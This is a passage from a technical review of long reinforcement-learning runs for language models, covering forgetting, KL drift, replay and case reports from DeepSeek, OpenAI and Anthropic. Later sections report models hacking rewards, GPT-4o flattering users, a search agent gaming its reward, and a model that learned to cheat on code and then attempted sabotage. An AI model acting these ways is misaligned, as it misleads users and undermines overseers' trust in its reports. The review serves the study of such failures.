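Liu and colleagues set out to test the number of rollouts per prompt, but they changed other things with it. The BroRL run used 128 prompts per step instead of 512, so each step had eight times as many rollouts in total, and the learning rate was about 2.8 times as high. Khatri and colleagues tested the number of rollouts per prompt and the total batch size separately. Varying the number per prompt from 8 to 32 barely changed the curves when the total was fixed, but making the total batch larger raised the ceiling. BroRL's advantage could therefore come partly or wholly from its larger batch. However, Khatri and colleagues didn't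 test groups anywhere near as large as 512, so the mass-balance explanation may still hold at that size.

The experiments with one training example directly test the effect of repetition, because Wang and colleagues used the same model and settings with training sets of different sizes. At their best checkpoints, policies trained on 1, 2, 1,209 and 7,500 problems all averaged between 35.7% and 36.7% on the maths benchmarks, so extreme repetition did not prevent large gains in single-attempt accuracy. However, those scores do not measure pass@256, where the overtraining study found most of the damage from repeated passes, and the starting model could gain a lot from better formatting.

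The evidence on resetting the reference model is only correlational, and it does not favour resets. ProRL used resets and levelled off, while ScaleRL and Olmo 3.1 had no reference model to reset and kept improving on some tasks. These runs differed too much in model, data and batch size to show whether resets help or hurt. A useful test would continue training from the same checkpoint with and without resets, keeping everything else the same.

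Broad training has better support, but not over thousands of steps. The Olmo developers showed that adding other domains protected chat performance in their comparison, and Khatri and colleagues found that training on maths and code together gave a similar maths ceiling to training on maths alone (0.595 and 0.610). Neither study compared narrow and broad runs over thousands of steps on skills that both had left out of training. A broad mix is a sensible precaution for the tasks it includes, but its value for other tasks remains uncertain.

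## Drift from the starting model and the forgetting of other skills

Reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than SFT on the same task. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared the two on checkpoints saved partway through pretraining. Training on maths with reinforcement learning preserved performance on six other benchmarks, while SFT lowered it. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found that several reasoning models lost almost none of their ability to follow instructions after further reinforcement learning.

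A developer in the middle of a long run wants to know what more steps of the same method will do. The leading explanation for the difference between the methods is that reinforcement learning keeps the model closer to its starting point. If that is right, longer runs should cause more forgetting, because they usually move the model further.

### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. Their reinforcement-learning runs used a yes-or-no reward and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including exam questions and short programming tasks, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

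Models that have learned little of a new task have usually forgotten little, so a fair comparison needs equal progress on that task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and selected those with the best combinations of new-task accuracy and old skills. At the same new-task accuracy, the reinforcement-learning models retained much more of their old skills than the SFT models. Their scores on old tasks hardly changed as they improved on the new one, while those of the SFT models fell. The difference was largest on maths, where even small gains from SFT came with large losses on other tasks.

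They propose that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task, regardless of the training method. They put the starting model first in the formula, the reverse of the usual order in training recipes. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

For a cleaner test, they took a tiny network that could recognise clothing and tell odd digits from even ones, and trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different policies were equally accurate. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%.

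The earlier three-route example shows how much equally accurate policies can differ in their drift from the starting model. The starting model takes the correct routes A and B with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 and is otherwise wrong. Each policy below is correct 99% of the time.

| Policy | A | B | Wrong | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible drift | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Small policy-gradient steps | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
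| SFT on solutions that all use B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.20 |

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce solutions that the policy already samples, so it tends to end near the smallest drift from the starting model that solves the task. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model toward its example solutions, however far they are from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training reaches the smallest drift exactly, but their proof assumes that the policy fits its own correct outputs almost perfectly in each round before sampling again. Training with ordinary small steps only comes close to that minimum.

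If drift causes the forgetting, SFT on examples that require little drift should cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels required the least drift, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on labels produced by a network trained with reinforcement learning caused the same amount of forgetting as that network's own training. Both tests support the explanation well, but only for a tiny network.

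They also used the chemistry task to test which part of reinforcement learning limits the drift. Reinforcing the model's own correct answers without penalising wrong ones preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. Training on good and bad answers written by other models caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The benefit therefore seems to come from training on the model's own outputs, as Huan and colleagues also concluded.

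### A weaker link between KL and forgetting

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and GRPO on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives changes in percentage points for the largest Llama model. The SFT examples came from a 70-billion-parameter model.

| Trained on | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
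|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Exam questions | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Like Shenfeld and colleagues, they attribute the difference to training on the model's own outputs. The outputs must also be recent. SFT on correct answers generated by the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each epoch avoided most of it and takes less compute than sampling at every step.

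Their results agree less well with the claim about KL divergence. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. They give detailed figures for the two smallest models on three tasks each. In all six cases, GRPO had both the smallest KL divergence and the least forgetting. But between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL divergence caused less forgetting in four of the six cases.

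Part of the discrepancy probably comes from combining tasks whose KL values are not comparable. Training the small Llama model on Countdown with GRPO produced a KL divergence of 70.6 and no forgetting. The small Qwen model, trained on its own answers to exam questions, had a KL divergence of only 3.0 but lost 14 points on other tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues used a single language model and fitted a curve instead of a straight line, both of which make a closer fit more likely. The KL estimates in *Retaining by Doing* also use only 100 examples, so they may be noisy.

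Other studies find the same inconsistency. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, although each correlation used only six trained models. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the circuits in a 3-billion-parameter model, which are groups of components that work together on a task. Reinforcement learning preserved more circuits than SFT but learned the new task more slowly. The paper suggests that damage to circuits may explain some forgetting that KL divergence misses.

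KL divergence is therefore good at distinguishing models trained with reinforcement learning from those trained with SFT, but much less reliable at ranking models trained in similar ways. A developer comparing step 1,000 with step 5,000 of the same run needs the ranking.

### SFT checkpoints that fell and recovered

Two studies of SFT tested many checkpoints and found opposite patterns. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained models to combine the values of four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-domain test.

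During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), accuracy on the out-of-domain test peaked at checkpoint 140 for a Llama model and 120 for a Qwen model, then fell. Llama's loss and accuracy under the original rule kept improving, so an ordinary check for overfitting would have missed the decline. When Jin and colleagues then started reinforcement learning from different Llama checkpoints, runs that began between checkpoints 420 and 1,200 recovered some of the lost accuracy, but none exceeded the early SFT peak. At those checkpoints, the model already solved about 40% to 80% of problems of the type it was trained on, which gave reinforcement learning a useful mix of successes and failures.

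This test is an unusual measure of forgetting because it requires the model to break a rule it has just practised. A model could get worse at the test without losing an unrelated skill such as French.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained base models on about 20,000 long maths solutions. After one epoch, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was worse at following instructions and at open-ended chat. After eight epochs, it was better at both than at the start, with its instruction-following score up from 64.2% to 68.9%. Its science score had also risen, from 44.1% to 63.3%. The outputs became very long during the early dip and shorter as the scores recovered, which suggests that the model first copied the length of the solutions and only later learned to use it well.

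The recovery had limits. A 20-billion-parameter model from another family scored lower on instruction following after training than before, and the trained models became more likely to answer harmful requests. When Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, held it constant and trained for 16 epochs, scores fell broadly again, even on maths.

Testing at too few checkpoints would have been misleading in both studies. Testing the card-playing model only at the end of SFT and after reinforcement learning would have made it seem that reinforcement learning had produced a skill the model had already gained and then lost during SFT. Stopping the maths run after one epoch would have made a temporary dip look like lasting damage. A drop in performance that coincides with a change in output length is therefore worth rechecking before abandoning the run.

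### What this implies for longer runs

The evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting comes mostly from short runs. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models for one epoch, and Chen and colleagues trained theirs for two epochs, or roughly 200 to 300 steps. Neither result shows that forgetting stays low over ten thousand steps.

If KL divergence does drive forgetting, long runs will probably cause more forgetting. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run ten times as long would have about a hundred times the KL divergence. The rate will differ with other algorithms and rewards.

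Drift can also continue after accuracy stops improving. Suppose the policy in the second row of the three-route table gradually shifts probability from route B to route A, until A has a probability of 0.98 and B has 0.01. The policy is still right 99% of the time, but the KL divergence has risen from 0.48 to 1.28. Long training on solved problems could therefore increase the risk of forgetting without improving the model's skill.

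Reinforcement learning may also cause more forgetting when the new task is very different from what the model already does. Chen and colleagues simulated this by representing the old and new skills as simple bell-shaped distributions. Reinforcement learning preserved the old skill when the new one was close to the policy's existing behaviour, but the policy began to lose the old skill as the distance grew.

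The few measurements taken during runs show skills being lost at very different rates. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on reasoning alone. Its score on a perception task fell below the starting level after about 100 steps and ended 7% lower. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo run, factual recall fell mostly in the first 750 steps and then almost levelled off, while chat performance kept getting worse.

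The most extreme losses occurred in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), which trained a language-model agent that also had to evaluate and revise its own actions. The agent relied only on instructions in the prompt for some of these functions, and training made it worse at following them. The score eventually fell to zero in every run.

Limited drift does not guarantee a good result either. In a rubric-based run in *Autorubric* (2026), the score on 81 held-out prompts peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45, although KL divergence remained bounded. A developer who relied on KL divergence alone would have missed this decline. Because the decline was on the trained task, it provides little evidence about forgetting.

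None of these studies tracked both KL divergence and unrelated skills over thousands of steps, so those skills could decline steadily, drop early and then level off, or collapse late in the run.

### KL penalties

*Retaining by Doing* found that GRPO struck a similar balance between learning and forgetting with a KL penalty weight of 0.05 and with no penalty, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty affected over-optimisation much as early stopping does. In a test by Yue and colleagues, it did not preserve pass@k.

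Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, explain why the usual penalty offers limited protection. They prove that the change in average reward on an old task is at most

reward range × √(H × D ÷ 2)

Suppose the old task has a reward of 0 or 1 and a maximum output length of 200 tokens. If the KL divergence between the old and new models averages 0.0001 per token, measured on the old task's prompts and the old model's outputs, accuracy on the old task can change by at most 10 points. If the divergence averages 0.01 per token, the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. The usual KL penalty is calculated on the new task's prompts, so it keeps the divergence on the old task small only if the two tasks are similar enough.

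They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on five image-based tasks, one after another, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is the remedy they propose.

| Method | Average just after learning each task | Average after all five | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | 59.5 |
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
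| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

GRPO caused less forgetting than SFT, but scores still fell by about 11 points on the tasks the model had learned and six on general benchmarks. At this model size, the penalty reduced learning by less than a point and raised the final average by almost four points. Luo and colleagues found no consistent benefit across model sizes, although the penalty reduced learning at every size.

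A KL penalty can greatly limit how much a model improves. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a penalty weight of 0.001. In the second stage of training, the penalty pulled the model back towards its reference model. The KL divergence between the two fell almost to zero, and the trained model's score on AIME 2024 stopped improving significantly.

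A penalty can work better when it applies directly to the skill at risk. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* added penalties for changes in how the agent evaluated and revised its actions, and the collapse stopped. The agent could then train for longer, but the extra steps improved its final performance only a little.

### Resetting the reference model

Resetting the reference model means the penalty no longer holds the policy close to the original starting model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long NVIDIA run that used resets and a penalty weight of only 0.0001. Its developers found that the penalty could come to dominate the loss and limit further learning. They reset the reference model when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving. One reset restored coding scores after a steep drop, but it also cleared the optimiser's memory of earlier gradients, which may explain part of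 the recovery.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a penalty that weakened over time but kept its original reference. In theory, both reach the same optimum if each stage runs to completion. The weakening penalty did better than a fixed one, and resets did better than both. Longer intervals between resets gave a better true reward for a given amount of drift, but required more compute.

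These results show that resets can help learning continue, but they do not measure whether old skills survive. If a policy has lost some of its ability in French before a reset, the new reference has lost it too. A developer who wants to preserve old skills would do better to keep the original starting model for comparison, even if training no longer uses it as the reference.

### Averaging, restoring and protecting weights

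Another way to limit drift is to average the trained model's weights with the starting model's. Each weight becomes

(1 − a) × starting weight + a × trained weight

where a is between 0 and 1. Setting a to 0.5 undoes half of every change, including the changes that taught the new task. A model's outputs do not vary in proportion to its weights, so this could keep much more or much less than half of the new skill. Trying several values of a needs no further training, only more testing.

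Jin and colleagues tested a related operation that fully restores part of the weights. They used singular value decomposition to split each weight matrix into directions and strengths. SFT had barely changed the strengths but had rotated the directions. Restoring a limited set of directions to their values at the best early checkpoint recovered out-of-domain accuracy in the Llama model, but restoring a larger set greatly reduced accuracy on the trained task. The Qwen model responded much less.

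This makes partial averaging seem plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment undid damage from SFT rather than from a long reinforcement-learning run. Undoing part of a change can also do harm. In the earlier experiment that repeatedly kept only the largest component of GRPO's weight changes, the models became less safe than with ordinary GRPO.

Luo and colleagues propose CPO, which protects selected weights during training. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and penalises any further change to them. In their sequence of five tasks, the model learned only 0.3 points less with CPO than with GSPO, and its final average was 11 points higher. Protecting randomly chosen weights gave almost no benefit, so the choice of weights matters. Despite the higher average, there was still a serious loss on RealWorldQA, a test of questions about everyday scenes, where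 the starting model scored 68.2% and the CPO model 49.4%.

### Replaying old tasks

Replay extends domain mixing to skills the model already has by adding examples of old tasks to the new training. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows why this can be necessary. In its simplified model of one old and one new skill, SFT on new data alone reaches its optimum only when the old skill has disappeared, even though the model could represent both.

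Phan and colleagues replayed general tasks during their reasoning run and adjusted the weight of each objective as training progressed. An objective gets more weight if its loss is still falling quickly or fluctuating. With replay, the perception score ended 2% above its starting level, compared with 7% below without it, and they report reasoning results at least as good. By default, an objective whose priority score is 0.6 higher than another's gets only about 13% more weight, so the replayed examples themselves probably account for much of the benefit.

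Replay and a KL penalty can also work together. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that one penalty setting almost eliminated forgetting during SFT but also prevented almost all learning. A penalty weight of 0.001 combined with replay allowed as much learning as ordinary SFT, with less than a seventh of the forgetting. It is uncertain whether this combination works as well in reinforcement learning, since SFT causes more forgetting to begin with.

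A developer who has no old training data can use the starting model to generate some. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) shows that replaying these outputs during training is equivalent, on average, to penalising KL divergence from the starting model on the replayed material. The penalty therefore applies to the old skills, which is where the bound from Luo and colleagues implies it should apply. In one of the paper's experiments, replay let a model with only 2 million parameters learn four number tasks in sequence without losing the earlier ones.

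The main drawback of replaying old tasks is that it leaves less compute for the new one. If a fifth of every batch goes to old tasks, a run with a fixed budget has a fifth fewer examples of the new task. Problems from the new task may also need replay. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) studies training problems that a policy masters and then fails again later in the same run.

Developers can use replay without a verifier for every old skill. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, it mixed ordinary next-word prediction on pretraining text into the reinforcement-learning updates. The developer of a maths model could do the same with French text to help preserve the model's French, even though no program can mark a translation.

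## Reports from production training

Developers rarely publish measurements of how a long run affects skills outside its training set. But some have explained what went wrong while training models for release. Their accounts cover larger models and more complicated rewards than most of the experiments do, though in less detail.

### A preference reward limited to 400 steps

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describes two models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The first, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and correct format in maths, code and logic. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Each step used 32 questions, so the run made 1.6 passes over roughly 208,000 questions. R1-Zero therefore had far less opportunity to memorise its training problems than models that made dozens of passes over a few thousand.

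R1-Zero remained weak at writing and open-domain questions, which DeepSeek attributes to its narrow training. Its base model had never learned to answer such requests well, so R1-Zero probably never gained these skills, rather than forgetting them during training.

DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. R1 also had to handle ordinary requests, which no program can check. Its training alternated between two stages of supervised fine-tuning and two of reinforcement learning. The second reinforcement-learning stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

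DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers to questions that needed little reasoning, with an earlier DeepSeek model judging the pairs. When DeepSeek trained a language model against this reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. The reward model had not learned to judge programming, so a developer who tested only chat would have missed the decline. This looks like over-optimisation and negative transfer in the same run.

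*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* version of the paper, gives scores before and after each of R1's reinforcement-learning stages. The first stage focused on reasoning.

| Benchmark | Before stage 1 | After stage 1 | Before stage 2 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
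| Codeforces (rating) | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended chat) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended chat) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The reasoning stage improved factual recall and had mixed effects on chat. The second stage greatly improved chat, and the Codeforces rating rose too, so the limit of 400 steps seems to have prevented serious damage. However, the rating could have peaked at step 1,300 and slipped once the preference rewards began, which only a test at that step would show. The Arena-Hard gain may also overstate the improvement in chat, because DeepSeek used Arena-Hard's prompt format to label the reward model's training pairs.

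Guo and colleagues conclude that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training progresses. For tasks without a reliable reward, they rely on supervised data written by people and use reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. This precaution is sensible, but 400 steps is not a general threshold, because the safe number of steps depends on the reward model, the batch size and the learning rate. The chat score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model had already fallen by step 750.

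DeepSeek also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a bonus for keeping its reasoning in a single language, changing only the reward. Without the bonus, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The bonus kept the language consistent, left maths performance about the same and made coding slightly worse. This is direct evidence that unscored features of the output can drift further with more training steps, and that rewarding them can stop the drift with a modest loss in performance.

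### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also included newer data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

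A small example shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest reply scores 0.71 and the flattering one 0.69. At 40%, the scores are 0.68 and 0.72, so training starts to favour flattery even though the main reward still gives the honest reply a higher score. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

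OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. Its automated evaluations covered maths, coding, chat and personality, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user results were positive.

The trial with users gave OpenAI little independent evidence about the new reward, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the reward. A policy that had learned to win immediate approval should get good ratings whether or not it gives better advice.

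After the full release, OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal measurements for two days before concluding that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and then restored the earlier version of the model. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process, and it says that behavioural problems can now block a release even when the metrics look good.

This is a convincing example of a flawed reward, but it provides little evidence about long training. OpenAI does not give the number of training steps or report how sycophancy changed during the run. A shorter run with the same rewards might have produced a less sycophantic model, or the problem might have appeared almost immediately.

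### Goblins outside the "Nerdy" personality

A later OpenAI case gives better evidence of transfer, because the company measured the unwanted habit both where training had rewarded it and where it had not. ChatGPT offered several personalities, including "Nerdy", which was instructed to use playful language. A reward used to train that personality turned out to favour metaphors about goblins, gremlins and similar creatures.

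OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the cause. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word "goblin" to be included in the investigation. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

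The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4. Replies in the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The word appeared about 78 times as often per reply in that personality as in ChatGPT's other responses.

OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score outputs with those words higher. Although the reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, mentions of creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them.

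Goblin mentions can rise by the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions while remaining far more common with them. For example, they might go from 1% to 8% of replies with the instructions and from 0.01% to 0.08% without them. Shared weights could produce this pattern, because an update that adds the same amount to a rare word's logit in every context multiplies the word's probability by about the same factor everywhere. Tomihari's analysis of how updates spread between prompts suggests one way this could happen, but OpenAI did not test the mechanism.

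Unwanted habits can transfer between tasks, just as a useful skill can transfer from maths to code. A narrow reward can therefore have broad effects even if scores on other benchmarks stay the same. Benchmarks for maths or factual recall would not have detected the goblins, because mentioning a goblin does not make a correct answer wrong.

The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because developers often use outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for later SFT. OpenAI found many creature words in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It had retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality in GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data for future models, and it added an instruction to its coding tool,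 Codex, to suppress the habit in GPT-5.5.

The parallel rise during training makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but some other reward or dataset could have encouraged mentions of goblins both with and without the Nerdy instructions. Repeating the run without the Nerdy reward would test this.

### Cheating on code and other misbehaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training. The model learned to cheat for reward. It also began to cooperate with malicious requests and to attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent, although the training did not reward either behavior.

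The researchers found these changes because they tested for them. After further safety training on ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent, so a developer who checked only conversations could have concluded that the problem was gone.

This was a deliberate experiment with production tasks, not an accident in a model meant for release. Because the researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat, the study shows what can follow once a model learns to exploit its reward, but not how often models learn to do so in ordinary training.

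Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a model trained on shortcuts may learn a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator instead of doing the task. That might explain why cheating on one task leads to cheating on another. The goblins could have spread without such a strategy, simply because the same weights produce replies in every personality.

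### A search agent with a rising score and falling accuracy

Large developers seldom publish scores from the middle of a failed run. Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) reports such scores for a 4-billion-parameter search agent. Verma trained the agent on a small GPU budget, so the work is closer to an independent engineering project than to a large company's production run.

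The agent answers questions by searching a collection of documents. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts, all of which counted whether or not the answer was correct. The agent gained points for overlap with the correct answer and for "grounding", which measures how much of the answer appears in the retrieved text. It lost points for using many searches, repeating searches and writing invalid search commands.

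| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 500 | Held-out exact match is about 26.8% |
| 1,000 | Training score is about 0.50, but exact match is about 19.9% |
| 1,302 | Outputs become too long and training collapses |
| 1,416 | Training collapses again after Verma doubles the length limit |

Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference answer. According to the book's prose, reward and accuracy split at step 1,302, but its table shows that accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000. The run seems to have collapsed at step 1,302, several hundred steps after accuracy began to fall.

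The prose also describes an agent that had learned to search a lot, but the table shows about one search per question at step 1,000. The table is more plausible because the reward penalised extra searches. An agent could earn most of the points for good behaviour by searching once and copying words from whatever it found. The trained agent's grounding score at that step was about 88%.

To stop the agent from earning reward for good behaviour when its answer is wrong, Verma multiplies the four behavioural parts by F × sigmoid(F), where F is the overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1, and sigmoid(F) is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−F)). Suppose the behavioural parts add up to 0.4. With the original sum, a completely wrong answer gets a reward of 0.4. With the multiplier, it gets zero, and a perfect answer gets about 1.29.

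Verma argues that the second collapse proves the reward's structure was at fault, not the length limit. The collapse does show that the original limit was not the only problem. But in a later comparison of reward designs, an agent trained on the plain sum got worse without collapsing, while one rewarded only for correct answers collapsed. The second collapse may therefore have had another cause, such as unstable training. The earlier fall in accuracy fits over-optimisation better than the collapse does, because the agent was still working and its training score looked good.

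The size of that fall is uncertain. Verma's early tests used about 36 questions from each dataset. If the two scores came from tests of that size on six datasets, the 6.9-point drop would be about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. With 500 questions from each dataset, it would be more than six standard errors. The scores also depend on the testing procedure. Two 500-question evaluations of a later version of the agent gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the difference.

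Exact match measures performance on the task the agent was trained on, so this case is not evidence about other skills. It is a smaller and less controlled example of the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured with a separate gold model.

### Limits of the case reports

Production training is a poor experiment because developers change many things at once. OpenAI combined at least three changes in the GPT-4o update, and it calls its account of how they interacted an early assessment. To isolate the effect of user ratings, it would have to train the same model again without them. DeepSeek would need a matching run without the preference reward to show how much of the Codeforces decline that reward caused. Such runs are expensive, and a company that has fixed its product has little commercial reason to pay for them.

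Companies also choose which failures to describe. Users had noticed both the sycophancy and the goblins before OpenAI explained them. A gradual loss of skill in a rarely used language might never attract enough complaints to prompt an investigation. Successful runs are also hard to count, because developers have little reason to report a side effect that did not occur. The published cases therefore show that these failures happen in real products, but not how common they are.

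### Indirect evidence from frontier models

If long training with verifiers improved performance on checkable tasks at the expense of everything else, the most advanced models should show signs of it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). But METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

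The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks can grow even when performance on both improves, for example if scores rise by 30 points on checkable tasks and by 10 on open-ended ones. Successive models also differ in size, pretraining data and the tools they can use, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of longer reinforcement learning. The evidence counts against a general decline in open-ended work, but a particular model could still have lost some of its ability at such work during the last thousand steps of training.

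## How to detect when further training stops helping other tasks

To find out whether a run is still helping other tasks, a developer has to test its checkpoints on those tasks. Testing on new problems of the trained kind isn't enough, because a policy can keep improving on unseen maths problems while getting worse at French. Declines are hard to detect because many of the losses measured within single runs are only a point or two, and most benchmarks are too small to distinguish a change of that size from noise.

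### Choosing the tasks before the run

The developer should choose a panel of tasks before training starts, so that the results can't influence the choice. For a maths run, it might look like this:

| Group | Examples | Likely causes of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen problems of the trained kind | Problems held out of the training set | Memorisation, unstable training |
| Related tasks | Maths from other sources, short programs | Methods that suit only the training problems |
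| Distant tasks | French translation, factual recall | Forgetting, a change in answer format |
| Open-ended tasks | Ordinary chat requests | Over-optimisation of a judge's score, interference from other training |

The starting model and every saved checkpoint then get the same items, with the same prompts, sampling settings, length limit and program for reading the answers.

Panel tasks also need to stay out of the training mix. If the French score falls and the developer adds French text to fix it, the score no longer measures how the run affects skills it doesn't train, so it is worth keeping one or two distant tasks in reserve.

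*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write programs with machine-checked proofs, then tested them on three collections of tasks withheld from training. One collection used Verus, a verifier for the Rust language, and training had included neither Verus nor Rust. The models improved on all three collections. This is good evidence of transfer to related tasks, but all three involved proving programs correct, so the results don't show whether training affected distant skills.

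### How many test items a one-point drop needs

Suppose a model gets about half of the items right. A single right-or-wrong score then has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If two checkpoints each answer their own random set of n items, the difference between their accuracies has a variance of 0.5 ÷ n. For a one-point drop to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be half a point, or 0.005:

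n = 0.5 ÷ 0.005² = 20,000 items per checkpoint

Using the same items for both checkpoints helps a great deal, because items that both get right or both get wrong add nothing to the difference. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the variance in this case as

(q − Δ²) ÷ n

where q is the share of items whose outcome changes and Δ is the difference in accuracy. If 10% of outcomes change, a one-point drop needs about 4,000 items. For example, 220 items might go from right to wrong and 180 from wrong to right, a net loss of 40 out of 4,000.

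| Drop | Different items for each checkpoint | Same items, 10% change outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 points | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 points | 800 | 160 |

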